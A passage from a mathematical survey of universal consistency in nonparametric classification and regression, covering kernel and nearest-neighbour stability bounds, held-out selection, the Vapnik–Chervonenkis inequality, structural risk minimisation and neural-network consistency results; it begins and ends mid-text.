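whenever $h_n\to0$ and $nh_n^d\to\infty$, with $\rho=\beta_d$ for this kernel. For other kernels, $\rho$ depends on the kernel and the dimension. The theorem covers all *regular* kernels. These are nonnegative, stay above a positive constant on some ball around the origin, and have a finite integral even after one replaces each value $K(x)$ by the largest value of $K$ within a fixed distance of $x$. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|u\|^2}$ is regular.

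The kernel must satisfy some condition near the origin. An exercise in the book is to find a nonnegative kernel and a distribution with $L^*=0$ and no repeated inputs for which the expected risk is $1/2$ at every sample size and bandwidth. If the kernel has a negative integral and $X$ has a density, the expected risk tends to $1-L^*$, the highest error probability possible.

The theorem comes essentially from Krzyżak and Devroye (1989), in *An equivalence theorem for L1 convergence of the kernel regression estimate*. According to *Consistency of Kernel Regression Estimates*, the estimate is strongly consistent for bounded responses and regular kernels whenever $h_n\to0$ and $nh_n^d\to\infty$. These conditions are also necessary for universal consistency, a result the book credits to Krzyżak (1991), so no bandwidth sequence gives a kernel rule that is weakly but not strongly universally consistent.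 The theorem gives no guidance on choosing a bandwidth, because $h_n$ does not appear in the exponent of the bound and a poor choice affects only $n_0$.

An equivalence of this kind first appeared in density estimation, which aims to recover the density $f$ of $X$. The kernel estimate $f_n$ places a bump of area $1/n$ at each data point, and $J_n$ is now the integral of $|f_n-f|$. Devroye (1983), in *The Equivalence of Weak, Strong and Complete Convergence in L1*, proved that the probability of $J_n\ge\epsilon$ falls exponentially with $n$ under the same bandwidth conditions. The bounded differences inequality directly bounds the fluctuation of $J_n$ around its mean, because moving one data point moves one bump, which changes the integral by at most $2/n$.

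In one dimension with a nonnegative kernel, the expected error $\mathbf{E}J_n$ cannot fall faster than $n^{-2/5}$ for any density, while the fluctuation is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$. The fluctuation is therefore negligible relative to the mean, and $J_n/\mathbf{E}J_n$ tends to 1 almost surely.

### Nearest neighbours and cones

For the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, an example contributes a term of size at most $1/k$ to the estimate at every $x$ for which it is one of the $k$ nearest neighbours. The set of these $x$ depends on the other examples. If all the others lie far from most of the probability mass, a single example may be a neighbour of almost every new input. Such samples are unlikely, but they rule out a direct use of the bounded differences inequality.

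The proof therefore replaces the random neighbourhood by a fixed one. Suppose $X$ has a density, and let $\rho_n(x)$ be the radius at which the ball around $x$ has mass exactly $k/n$. That ball contains $k$ examples on average. Define

$$\eta_n^*(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\|X_i-x\|<\rho_n(x)\}.$$

An example at $x'$ now affects $x$ only if the ball centred at $x$ with radius $\|x-x'\|$ has mass at most $k/n$. By the covering lemma, the set of such $x$ has mass at most $\gamma_d k/n$, where $\gamma_d$ is the number of cones with a half-angle of 30 degrees needed to cover $\mathbb{R}^d$.

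Its proof rests on a property of triangles. Place the tip of such a cone at $x'$, and take two points $y$ and $y'$ in the cone at distances $a<b$ from the tip. The angle between them at the tip is at most 60 degrees, so by the law of cosines

$$\|y-y'\|^2\le a^2+b^2-ab=b^2-a(b-a)<b^2$$

when $a>0$. The farther point is therefore closer to the nearer point than to the tip.

Take the affected points in one cone, and let $x^*$ be the farthest of them from $x'$. (If there is no farthest point, take points whose distances from $x'$ approach the supremum.) Every other affected point in the cone is closer to $x^*$ than $x'$ is, so it lies in the ball centred at $x^*$ with $x'$ on its boundary. This ball has mass at most $k/n$ because $x^*$ is affected. The affected points in each cone therefore have mass at most $k/n$, and $\gamma_d$ cones cover the whole space.

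The same argument, applied to the sample instead of $\mu$, limits how many data points can have a given point among their $k$ nearest neighbours, which was the geometric step in Stone's theorem. In the plane, for example, the centre of a regular pentagon is the nearest neighbour of all five corners, because the sides are about 1.18 times as long as the distance from the centre to a corner. In a regular hexagon these lengths are equal, so the centre ties with the two adjacent corners as each corner's nearest neighbour.

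*Lectures on the Nearest Neighbor Method* (Biau and Devroye, 2015) gives the number of cones as 2 on the line and 6 in the plane. In high dimensions $d$, the number is at most $C_\delta(2+\delta)^d$ for any $\delta>0$, where the constant $C_\delta$ depends on $\delta$.

Replacing one example therefore changes $\eta_n^*$ by at most $1/k$ on each of two regions of mass at most $\gamma_dk/n$. The factors of $k$ cancel, so the integrated error changes by at most $2\gamma_d/n$.

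The real estimate $\eta_n$ differs from $\eta_n^*$ at $x$ by at most $|N(x)/k-1|$, where $N(x)$ is the number of examples in the fixed ball. This bound is the error $\eta_n^*$ would have if every label were 1, so it is stable as well. Since $N(x)$ has mean $k$ and standard deviation at most $\sqrt k$, the expected difference is at most $1/\sqrt k$, which is 0.1 when $k=100$. Together with Stone's theorem, this shows that both mean errors tend to zero when $k\to\infty$ and $k/n\to0$.

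| Rule | Largest change in the integrated error from one example | Bound on $\mathbf{P}\{L_n-L^*>\epsilon\}$ for $n>n_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | $2/n$ | $2e^{-n\epsilon^2/32}$ |
| Kernel | $2\rho/n$ | $2e^{-n\epsilon^2/(32\rho^2)}$ |
| $k$ nearest neighbours, if $X$ has a density | $2\gamma_d/n$, for $\eta_n^*$ | $2e^{-n\epsilon^2/(72\gamma_d^2)}$ |

The nearest-neighbour bound is much weaker in practice than the histogram bound. In the plane, $72\gamma_d^2=2{,}592$, so the bound is above 1 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and $n=100{,}000$. Matching the histogram's exponent of 31.25 at the same $\epsilon$ would require 8.1 million examples, and $n_0$ is still unknown.

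Biau and Devroye extend the result to weighted votes in which closer neighbours count at least as much as farther ones, only the nearest $k$ count, and no weight exceeds $\alpha/k$. Their bound is $4e^{-n\epsilon^2/(50\alpha^2\gamma_d^2)}$. The ordinary rule has $\alpha=1$. The constant is 50 rather than 72 only because their proof reserves less of $\epsilon$ for the means.

### The 1994 equivalence theorem

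In their 1994 paper, Devroye and colleagues drop the density assumption by breaking ties with random numbers, including one for the new input. They also allow the response $Y$ to be any bounded variable, with $\eta(x)$ its expected value at $x$. For this estimate, the following four statements are equivalent:

1. For every distribution with $|Y|\le M<\infty$ and every $\epsilon>0$, the probability of $J_n>\epsilon$ is exponentially small in $n$ beyond some $n_0$.
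2. For every distribution with bounded $Y$, $J_n\to0$ almost surely.
3. For every distribution with bounded $Y$, $J_n\to0$ in probability.
4. $k\to\infty$ and $k/n\to0$.

The first statement implies complete convergence and hence the second, which implies the third. The third implies the fourth by Stone's 1977 results, after averaging the estimate over the random numbers. The paper's new step is the proof that the fourth statement implies the first, which uses the cones and the bounded differences inequality.

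The equivalence requires convergence for every distribution. If $Y$ is always 0, the error is zero for any choice of $k$, so convergence for one distribution does not imply the conditions on $k$.

The exponential bound in the paper is $e^{-n\epsilon^2/(8M^2\gamma_d^2)}$, but its constant does not follow from the proof. With the random numbers as an extra coordinate, the covering lemma needs twice as many regions and gives a mass of at most $2\gamma_dk/n$. The calculation that follows uses $\gamma_dk/n$ instead. With the lemma's own value, one example can change each of the two fluctuating errors by $4M\gamma_d/n$ instead of $2M\gamma_d/n$, which makes the exponent four times smaller. The argument then proves

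$$\mathbf{P}\{J_n>\epsilon\}\le e^{-n\epsilon^2/(CM^2\gamma_d^2)}\quad\text{for all }n>n_0$$

with any $C>32$, where $n_0$ also depends on $C$. If $X$ has a density, the lemma does give $\gamma_dk/n$, and any $C>8$ works. The equivalence is unaffected, because the probabilities have a finite sum for every positive $C$.

The theorem extends to the average of $|\eta_n-\eta|^p$ for any finite $p\ge1$, because the error is bounded. It also holds for a random number of neighbours $K$, as long as $K$ is independent of the data and $K\to\infty$ and $K/n\to0$ almost surely.

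### Convergence at a point and on average

Earlier proofs used the step from pointwise to integrated convergence described above. Devroye and Wagner (1980), in *On the L1 Convergence of Kernel Estimators of Regression Functions*, applied it to kernel estimates but had to assume that $X$ has a density and that $\sum_n e^{-\alpha nh_n^d}$ is finite for every $\alpha>0$. Devroye (1981), in *On the Almost Everywhere Convergence of Nonparametric Regression Function Estimates*, proved almost sure convergence of $J_n$ for large classes of kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates, assuming only that the responses are bounded.

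The pointwise route requires more neighbours than Stone's conditions do. At a fixed $x$, the estimate is an average of only $k$ labels, each with weight $1/k$. The squared influences add up to $1/k$, so the probability of a given deviation falls exponentially in $k$ instead of $n$. For labels 0 and 1, Biau and Devroye give the bound

$$\mathbf{P}\{|\eta_n(x)-\mathbf{E}\eta_n(x)|\ge\epsilon\}\le4\exp\Big(-\frac{k\epsilon^2}{8+4\epsilon/3}\Big).$$

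These probabilities have a finite sum over $n$ for every $\epsilon$ if $k/\log n\to\infty$. The integrated error depends on all $n$ examples, each with an influence of order $1/n$, so the exponent contains $n$ and $k$ can grow arbitrarily slowly.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Pointwise Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Devroye, 1982) determined how fast $k$ must grow in each case. The table compares its conditions with those of the 1994 theorem. All of these conditions also require $k/n\to0$.

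| Mode of convergence, for every distribution with bounded responses | At almost every $x$ | Integrated error |
|---|---|---|
| In probability | $k\to\infty$ | $k\to\infty$ |
| Almost surely | $k/\log\log n\to\infty$ | $k\to\infty$ |
| Completely | $k/\log n\to\infty$ | $k\to\infty$ |

The pointwise conditions for the two stronger modes require mild regularity assumptions on $k$. For almost sure convergence, for example, the proof that the condition suffices assumes that $k$ never decreases and that doubling the sample size multiplies $k$ by at most a fixed factor. Kernel estimates behave similarly, with $nh_n^d$ in place of $k$. In *Distribution-Free Pointwise Consistency of Kernel Regression Estimate*, Greblicki, Krzyzak and Pawlak (1984) proved complete convergence at almost every $x$ for bounded responses when $nh_n^d/\log n\to\infty$.

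The iterated logarithm appears because the estimate at $x$ changes slowly. As with stored tie-breaking numbers, only about $0.69k$ new labels enter the average as the sample doubles. Biau and Devroye therefore check the estimate only at sample sizes that grow by a factor of $1+\delta$. Between two checks, at most about $5.4\delta k$ new examples enter, except with probability $e^{-\delta k/2}$, so the change in the average is bounded by an amount that shrinks with $\delta$. There are about $(\log n)/\delta$ checks by sample size $n$, and their failure probabilities have a finite sum if $k/\log\log n\to\infty$.

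Devroye and colleagues (1994) call this an "unnatural condition" for the integrated error and attribute it to the pointwise method of proof. Their "curiosity", an example in which $k$ grows like $\log\log\log n$, shows that the condition is unnecessary. The example is of purely theoretical interest, because such a $k$ reaches 3 only when $n$ has about 230 million digits.

The same contrast appears at ordinary sample sizes. Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let the labels be fair coin tosses independent of $X$, so that $\eta(x)=1/2$ everywhere. With $k=10$, the estimate at a given $x$ is off by 0.3 or more with probability 112/1,024, or about 11%. As the sample grows with $k$ fixed, closer neighbours with new labels replace the old ones, and errors of this size keep recurring at every $x$. A sample of a million examples, however, contains about 100,000 nearly separate groups of ten neighbours,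 so on practically every data set of that size about 11% of the inputs have such an error, and $J_n$ is close to its mean of 0.123.

Raising $k$ to 100 reduces the mean to 0.040 and the share of inputs with an error of at least 0.3 to about one in a billion. But if $k$ grows slowly enough, each $x$ is still among the badly estimated inputs at infinitely many sample sizes. A bound on the integrated error does not rule this out, and Devroye notes that deducing pointwise convergence from integrated convergence "is not simple".

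## Proofs by error counting: held-out selection and empirical risk minimisation

The stability proofs depend on the form of the rule, because they measure how far one example can move an estimate. Error counting applies to any classifier, however the learner arrived at it. Let $\hat L_m(\phi)$ be the share of $m$ fresh examples that a fixed classifier $\phi$ misclassifies, and let $L(\phi)$ be its risk. The share is an average of $m$ independent variables that equal 0 or 1 and have mean $L(\phi)$, so by Hoeffding's inequality

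$$\mathbf{P}\{|\hat L_m(\phi)-L(\phi)|>\epsilon\}\le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

### Choosing from a finite list

Suppose a learner has trained $N$ candidate classifiers and keeps the one, $\hat\phi$, with the fewest errors on $m$ held-out examples. The probability that any candidate's error rate is off by more than $\epsilon/2$ is at most $N$ times Hoeffding's bound. If all of them are within $\epsilon/2$, the risk of $\hat\phi$ exceeds its error rate by at most $\epsilon/2$. That error rate is no higher than the best candidate's, which in turn exceeds the best candidate's risk by at most $\epsilon/2$. Hence

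$$\mathbf{P}\Big\{L(\hat\phi)-\min_{j\le N}L(\phi_j)>\epsilon\Big\}\le 2N e^{-m\epsilon^2/2}.$$

The number of candidates has little effect on how many held-out examples are needed. With 100 candidates, 10,000 held-out examples and $\epsilon=0.05$, the bound is 0.00075. With 10,000 candidates it rises to 0.075, and about 3,700 more held-out examples bring it back to 0.00075.

Devroye (1988) points out in *Automatic Pattern Recognition* that the bound for this kind of selection holds for every training set. The training examples can be dependent or full of errors, as long as the held-out examples are independent draws from the right distribution. The list can also mix nearest-neighbour rules, linear classifiers and trees, and most of the rules on it can be inconsistent.

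A typical use is choosing $k$ for the nearest-neighbour rule. With $n$ training examples there are $n$ possible values of $k$, and Devroye shows that the expected risk of the selected rule tends to the Bayes error if $m/\log n\to\infty$. Under the same condition, the bound $2ne^{-m\epsilon^2/2}$ is eventually below $n^{-2}$, so the loss from imperfect selection converges to zero completely. If the risk of one of the candidates converges completely to the Bayes error, so does the risk of the selected classifier.

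The errors must be counted on held-out data. When the inputs are distinct, $k=1$ makes no errors on the training examples, so choosing $k$ by training error would always select $k=1$.

### Turning weak consistency into strong consistency

Selection from a list can turn any weakly universally consistent rule $g$ into a strongly universally consistent one:

1. Split the $n$ examples into two halves, and cut the first half into about $\sqrt n/2$ separate blocks of $\sqrt n$ examples.
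2. Train $g$ on each block.
3. Keep the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the second half.

To see why this works, fix a distribution and an $\epsilon>0$, and call a block bad if the classifier trained on it has excess risk above $\epsilon/2$. Since $g$ is weakly consistent, the probability of a bad block tends to zero as the blocks grow, so it is below $1/2$ once $n$ is large enough. The blocks are independent, so all of them are bad with probability at most $2^{-\sqrt n/2}$, apart from rounding. If at least one block is good, the selected classifier can have excess risk above $\epsilon$ only if it is worse than the best candidate by more than $\epsilon/2$. The selection bound with $\sqrt n/2$ candidates and $n/2$ held-out examples then gives

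$$\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_n>\epsilon\}\le 2^{-\sqrt n/2}+\sqrt n\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/16}.$$

Both terms have a finite sum over $n$, so the risk of the new rule converges completely, and therefore almost surely.

The argument needs no rate for $g$. Markov's inequality could not prove strong consistency because the expected excess risk of any rule can fall arbitrarily slowly. Here the failure probability on one block only has to drop below $1/2$. Since the blocks are independent, the probability that all of them fail is then exponentially small in the number of blocks.

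With $n=10{,}000$, there are 50 blocks of 100 examples and 5,000 held-out examples. If each block is bad with probability at most $1/2$, all 50 are bad with probability at most $2^{-50}$, about $9\cdot10^{-16}$. The selection term is much larger, at 0.19 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and about $1.4\cdot10^{-9}$ for $\epsilon=0.2$. With $n=20{,}000$, the term for $\epsilon=0.1$ falls to 0.0005.

The conversion repairs the run-of-ones rule, whose risk returns to $1/2$ at infinitely many sample sizes. Under fair labels, a block of 100 is bad when its last six labels are all 1, which has probability $1/64$, so on average fewer than one of the 50 blocks is bad. A classifier from a bad block has risk $1/2$ and makes about 2,500 errors on the held-out half, so the converted rule has practically no chance of selecting it. The converted rule's risk returns to $1/2$ at only finitely many sample sizes.

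However, each candidate is trained on only $\sqrt n$ examples. If the excess risk of $g$ falls like $n^{-1/4}$, that of a typical candidate falls like $n^{-1/8}$. Fewer, larger blocks are better, and about $2\log_2 n$ blocks are enough, because the probability that all are bad is then at most $n^{-2}$. With a million examples, this means 40 blocks of 12,500 instead of 500 blocks of 1,000. The learner can also add to the list the classifier that $g$ produces from the whole first half. The risk of the selected classifier then exceeds the risk of that one by at most the selection error.

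The conversion produces a new rule, so it doesn't show that $g$ itself is strongly consistent. It requires independent examples and a bounded loss, but uses nothing about the inputs or how $g$ works. Under those two conditions, a strongly universally consistent rule therefore exists wherever a weakly universally consistent one does. In computational learning theory, the same device is called confidence boosting, and it turns a learner that succeeds with some fixed probability into one that succeeds with probability as close to 1 as desired.

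### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality

Empirical risk minimisation dispenses with held-out data. It picks from a class $\mathcal{C}$ a classifier $\hat\phi_n$ with the fewest errors on the $n$ training examples. Let

$$G_n=\sup_{\phi\in\mathcal{C}}|\hat L_n(\phi)-L(\phi)|$$

be the largest gap between training error and risk in the class. By the same comparison as for a finite list,

$$L(\hat\phi_n)-\inf_{\phi\in\mathcal{C}}L(\phi)\le 2G_n.$$

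For an infinite class, $G_n$ can stay large even when each fixed classifier's training error is close to its risk. Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let the label always be 1. Suppose the class consists of the classifier that always outputs 1 and every classifier that outputs 1 only on a finite set. Each of the finite-set classifiers has risk 1 and, if fixed in advance, almost surely has training error 1. But for every data set, the class also contains a classifier that outputs 1 exactly at the training inputs. This classifier has training error 0 and risk 1, so $G_n=1$ at every sample size, and empirical risk minimisation may select it even though the class contains a perfect classifier.

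Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 how to bound the gap by counting. An infinite class can still label a given set of $n$ points in only finitely many ways. Let $S(\mathcal{C},n)$ be the largest number of labellings that $\mathcal{C}$ can produce on any $n$ points. In the version that Devroye and colleagues prove,

$$\mathbf{P}\{G_n>\epsilon\}\le 8\,S(\mathcal{C},n)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/32}$$

for every distribution, every $n$ and every $\epsilon>0$.

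A union bound over the labellings does not prove this directly, because two classifiers that agree on all the data can have different risks. The proof removes the risk in the following way, assuming $n\epsilon^2\ge2$ since the bound is otherwise trivial:

1. Imagine a second sample of $n$ examples, independent of the first. If some classifier has a gap above $\epsilon$ on the first sample, its error rate on the second is within $\epsilon/2$ of its risk with probability at least $1/2$, by Chebyshev's inequality. The two error rates then differ by more than $\epsilon/2$. So $\mathbf{P}\{G_n>\epsilon\}$ is at most twice the probability that some classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by more than $\epsilon/2$.
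2. Swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples does not change their joint distribution. Each difference can therefore carry a random sign $\sigma_i$, equal to $1$ or $-1$ with probability $1/2$ each. If the signed average of the differences exceeds $\epsilon/2$, the signed average of the errors on one of the samples exceeds $\epsilon/4$. This costs another factor of 2.
3. Now hold the data fixed, so that only the signs are random. Classifiers that label the data in the same way have the same signed average, so at most $S(\mathcal{C},n)$ averages remain.
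4. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of these exceeds $\epsilon/4$ in absolute value with probability at most $2e^{-n\epsilon^2/32}$. Multiplying by the number of labellings and the two factors of 2 gives the result.

If the class has finite VC dimension $V>2$, then $S(\mathcal{C},n)\le n^V$. The exponential factor decays faster than any power of $n$ grows, so the bounds are summable and $G_n\to0$ almost surely. If $S(\mathcal{C},n)=2^n$ for every $n$, the bound is useless.

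Classifiers on the line that output 1 up to some threshold can label $n$ points in only $n+1$ ways. For this class, the result is essentially the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem of 1933, by which the observed share of values below $z$ converges to its probability uniformly in $z$. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the bound is about 0.26 for 200,000 examples and 0.00016 for 300,000. The constants are not the best possible, since the original paper has 8 instead of 32 in the exponent. Devroye and colleagues chose the weaker version because its proof is easier to read.

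The inequality also extends held-out selection to infinite lists. For example, a learner may rescale each of the $d$ measurements before applying the nearest-neighbour rule with $k=1$. There are infinitely many scales to choose from, but as they vary, the labels of $m$ held-out points change only when some point gets a different nearest neighbour. Devroye and colleagues show that $n$ training examples give at most $(mn^2/2)^d$ different labellings. A held-out sample that grows faster than $\log n$ is therefore large enough to choose the scales, just as it was for choosing $k$.

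### Why a large gap does not keep returning

For a fixed class, if $G_n$ converges in probability, it also converges almost surely. Risks in general do not have this property, as the run-of-ones rule shows. $G_n$ has it because it depends on averages over the whole sample, and an average over $n$ examples is an average of the averages over $n-1$ of them.

To see this, leave out each of the $n$ examples in turn and compute a classifier's error rate on the remaining $n-1$. The mean of these $n$ error rates is the error rate on the full sample. The largest gap on the full sample is therefore at most the mean of the $n$ largest gaps with one example left out. Now suppose we know which $n$ examples arrived first, but not their order, along with all the later examples. Each of the $n$ is equally likely to have arrived last, so the expected value of $G_{n-1}$ given this information is exactly that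 mean. Hence

$$\mathbf{E}\{G_{n-1}\mid \text{the first } n \text{ examples without their order, and all later ones}\}\ge G_n.$$

A sequence with this property is a reverse submartingale. Nonnegative reverse submartingales with finite means converge almost surely, and if $G_n\to0$ in probability, the limit must be zero. J. Michael Steele reached the same conclusion in 1978 using the theory of subadditive processes.

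There is also a bound for each $n$. Read backwards from a large sample size down to $n$, the gaps form an ordinary submartingale, and Doob's maximal inequality gives

$$\mathbf{P}\Big\{\sup_{m\ge n}G_m\ge\epsilon\Big\}\le\frac{\mathbf{E}G_n}{\epsilon}.$$

Markov's inequality gives the same upper bound for the single event $G_n\ge\epsilon$, so covering all later sample sizes as well does not weaken the bound. If the mean gap at $n=100{,}000$ is 0.001, the gap reaches 0.05 at that size or any later one with probability at most 2%.

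The bounded differences inequality gives another proof. Replacing one example changes every error rate by at most $1/n$, so it changes $G_n$ by at most $1/n$, and

$$\mathbf{P}\{G_n\ge\mathbf{E}G_n+t\}\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

This implies complete convergence whenever $\mathbf{E}G_n\to0$. It also applies when the class changes with $n$, unlike the submartingale argument, which compares gaps over the same class. But the submartingale argument does not need a bounded loss.

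For a fixed class and distribution, then, the weak and strong forms of uniform convergence coincide. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that the gap tends to zero exactly when $\mathbf{E}\log N_n/n\to0$, where $N_n$ is the number of labellings that the class produces on the $n$ inputs drawn. Devroye and colleagues also cite a geometric criterion by Talagrand for general classes of sets. By this criterion, uniform convergence fails only if there is a region of positive probability in which, with probability one, the class can pick out every subset of the sample points that fall there.

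### Classes that grow with the sample

Convergence to the best risk in a fixed class is not yet consistency. For any class with finite VC dimension and any $\delta>0$, some distribution has

$$\inf_{\phi\in\mathcal{C}}L(\phi)-L^*>\tfrac12-\delta.$$

Otherwise, at some fixed sample size, empirical risk minimisation over the class would have expected risk clearly below $1/2$ for every distribution with $L^*=0$. No rule can achieve this, so the class has to grow.

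Let $\mathcal{C}_1,\mathcal{C}_2,\dots$ be classes with finite VC dimensions $V_1,V_2,\dots$ that are rich in the limit, meaning that for every distribution the lowest risk in $\mathcal{C}_k$ tends to $L^*$ as $k\to\infty$. At sample size $n$, let the rule minimise the training error over $\mathcal{C}_{k_n}$. Devroye and colleagues show that this rule is strongly universally consistent if

$$k_n\to\infty\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{V_{k_n}\log n}{n}\to0.$$

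The proof splits the excess risk into an estimation error and an approximation error:

$$L_n-L^*=\Big(L_n-\inf_{\phi\in\mathcal{C}_{k_n}}L(\phi)\Big)+\Big(\inf_{\phi\in\mathcal{C}_{k_n}}L(\phi)-L^*\Big).$$

The estimation error is at most twice the largest gap, so it exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at most

$$8\exp\Big(V_{k_n}\log n-\frac{n\epsilon^2}{128}\Big).$$

Since $V_{k_n}\log n / n \to 0$, these probabilities have a finite sum. The approximation error tends to zero because the classes are rich in the limit. It can do so arbitrarily slowly, since for any such classes and any sequence tending to zero, the approximation error for some distribution eventually exceeds that sequence. As in the stability proofs, this slowness does not prevent almost sure convergence, because the slow term is deterministic.

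For example, let $\mathcal{C}_k$ be the set of classifiers on the line that output 1 on a union of at most $k$ intervals. Its VC dimension is $2k$, so $k_n=\sqrt n$ satisfies the conditions. But the bound is of no use at ordinary sample sizes, since for $\epsilon=0.1$ it falls below 1 only at about half a trillion examples.

The histogram rule on the unit cube is also a case of empirical risk minimisation, because the majority vote makes the fewest training errors among all classifiers that are constant on each cell. With $k$ cells, this class can label the data in at most $2^k$ ways, however large the sample is, so the estimation error exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at most $8\cdot2^k e^{-n\epsilon^2/128}$. These bounds have a finite sum over $n$ if $k/n\to0$. Since $k$ is about $1/h_n^d$, this is the usual condition $nh_n^d\to\infty$. This gives a second proof of the histogram theorem,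 which has a worse constant in the exponent but does not require estimating $\eta$.

### Complexity penalties

The sequence $k_n$ is fixed in advance and so cannot suit every distribution. If the Bayes classifier is a single interval, $\sqrt n$ intervals are far too many. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore proposed structural risk minimisation, in which the data also choose the class. The rule minimises

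$$\hat L_n(\phi)+r(j,n),\qquad r(j,n)=\sqrt{\frac{32\,V_j\log(en)}{n}},$$

over all classes $\mathcal{C}_j$ and all $\phi\in\mathcal{C}_j$. The penalty $r(j,n)$ is roughly the size of gap that the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality allows for in $\mathcal{C}_j$.

For unions of intervals and 10,000 examples, the penalty is 0.256 for one interval and 0.362 for two, so a second interval must reduce the training error by more than 10.6 percentage points to be included. With a million examples, the threshold is 1.3 points.

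This rule is strongly universally consistent if the classes are rich in the limit and $\sum_j e^{-V_j}$ is finite, as it is when the VC dimensions increase strictly. Devroye and colleagues credit the theorem mainly to Lugosi and Zeger. In the proof, the risk of the selected classifier can exceed its penalised training error by more than $\epsilon$ only if this happens in some class. The penalty cancels the number of labellings in each class:

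$$\sum_j 8\,n^{V_j}e^{-n(\epsilon+r(j,n))^2/32}\le 8e^{-n\epsilon^2/32}\sum_j n^{V_j}(en)^{-V_j}=8e^{-n\epsilon^2/32}\sum_j e^{-V_j}.$$

These bounds are summable over $n$. In the other direction, the smallest penalised error overall is at most the smallest in any fixed class $\mathcal{C}_k$. The penalty for $\mathcal{C}_k$ vanishes as $n$ grows, so in the limit the risk is at most the lowest risk in $\mathcal{C}_k$. This holds for every $k$, and by richness in the limit the lowest risk in $\mathcal{C}_k$ approaches the Bayes error as $k$ grows, so the rule's risk converges to the Bayes error.

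The penalties improve the rate as well. For some constant $c$,

$$\mathbf{E}L_n-L^*\le\inf_k\Big(c\sqrt{\frac{V_k\log n}{n}}+\inf_{\phi\in\mathcal{C}_k}L(\phi)-L^*\Big).$$

If the Bayes classifier belongs to some $\mathcal{C}_k$, the excess risk is of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, even if the user does not know $k$. This is consistent with the slow-rate theorem, because no sequence of classes with finite VC dimension covers all classifiers on $\mathbb{R}^d$.

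The user still has to know the VC dimensions, or at least upper bounds on them. Buescher and Kumar avoided this in 1996 by going back to held-out selection. Their method takes the first $m$ inputs and lists every way the classes can label them. For each labelling it keeps one classifier from the simplest class that can produce it, and then it selects from these at most $2^m$ candidates by their errors on the other $n-m$ examples. If the classes are nested and rich in the limit, the method is strongly universally consistent when $m/\log n\to\infty$ and $m/n\to0$. Because the list grows so fast with $m$, only a few inputs can be used to build it. With 10,000 examples and $\epsilon=0.1$, the selection bound is below 1 only for $m\le70$.

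Computation is a more serious difficulty for all these methods, because minimising the number of training errors over a rich class usually takes time exponential in the size of the problem. A fast algorithm exists for unions of intervals, but Devroye and colleagues warn that many of these rules are unlikely to reach practical software.

### Neural networks

A network with one hidden layer of $k$ units computes a weighted sum of $k$ terms $\sigma(a_i\cdot x+b_i)$, and the classifier outputs 1 where the sum exceeds a threshold. The sigmoid $\sigma$ rises from one constant level to another. As $k$ grows, such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set, so the classes are rich in the limit.

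If $\sigma$ is a step function, each hidden unit divides the inputs by a hyperplane. Counting the possible divisions shows that the network can label $n$ points in at most $(en)^{kd+2k+1}$ ways. By the theorem on growing classes, the network with the fewest training errors is then strongly universally consistent if $k\to\infty$ and $k\log n/n\to0$. Farago and Lugosi (1993) proved this in *Strong universal consistency of neural network classifiers*. The result applies to an exact minimiser of the training error, and their algorithm for finding one takes time exponential in $kd$.

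Smooth sigmoids are harder to treat, because the VC dimension can be infinite even for a fixed number of units and a sigmoid that looks entirely ordinary. In 1995 Lugosi and Zeger replaced the error count by the mean absolute difference between the network's output and the label, and required the absolute values of the output weights to add up to at most $\beta_n$. Devroye and colleagues prove weak universal consistency of the exact minimiser for every sigmoid if $k_n\to\infty$, $\beta_n\to\infty$ and

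$$\frac{k_n\beta_n^2\log(k_n\beta_n)}{n}\to0.$$

The failure probabilities in the proof are of order $e^{-cn/\beta_n^2}$, where the constant $c$ depends on $\epsilon$. If $\beta_n^2\log n/n\to0$ also holds, their sum is finite and the convergence is almost sure.

Krzyzak, Linder and Lugosi (1996), in *Nonparametric Estimation and Classification Using Radial Basis Function Nets*, prove consistency for networks whose units respond to the distance from a centre. They too consider networks that minimise the empirical risk exactly.

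Practitioners train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and need not reach a minimum. *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate* (Drews and Kohler, 2024) analyses this procedure for regression. The estimate is a weighted sum of $K_n$ deep networks, each with $r\ge2d$ units per layer. The inner weights start at random values and the outer weights at zero. Gradient descent reduces the squared error plus a small penalty on the outer weights. The step size is very small, and the number of steps is its reciprocal times a logarithmic factor.

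The expected squared error of this estimate tends to zero for every distribution in which $Y^2$ has a finite mean. This is weak consistency, since it concerns the mean at each sample size. Drews and Kohler prove it by limiting complexity through the size of the initial weights and the number of steps, because a parameter count is no use when there are far more parameters than examples. The inner weights barely move during training, but with so many networks, some have suitable inner weights from the start, and gradient descent only has to find the right outer weights for them. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing". It requires $K_n$ to grow faster than $n^r\log n$. For inputs in the plane, $r$ is at least 4, and $n^4\log n$ is about $7\cdot10^{12}$ at $n=1{,}000$.

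Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, state a strong consistency theorem for networks whose width or depth is at least $n$. The units compute $\max(0,u)$, and the number of nonzero weights is at most proportional to $n$. The classifier minimises the logistic loss exactly over these networks. Ko and Huo describe it as computationally feasible because the loss is convex. However, the loss is convex in the network's output, not in its weights, and they do not analyse a training algorithm.

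There is also reason to doubt the theorem's proof. Ko and Huo remark that it uses only the fact that the minimiser classifies every training example correctly. For some distributions no classifier can do this, because the same input can recur with different labels. Even where a perfect fit is possible, it does not guarantee a low risk. A network of this type with a number of weights proportional to $n$ can place a narrow spike at every training input with label 1 and output 0 elsewhere, so it can come as close as desired to the earlier memorising rule with training error 0 and risk 1. The minimiser of the logistic loss may behave better, but a proof would have to use more than the perfect fit. Drews and Kohler also cite a 2021 result by Kohler and Krzyżak that, for general input distributions, the error of estimates that interpolate the training data does not tend to zero.

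### Support vector machines

Support vector machines avoid the computational problem by replacing the error count with a convex loss. Write the labels as $-1$ and $1$. The machine chooses the function $f$ that minimises

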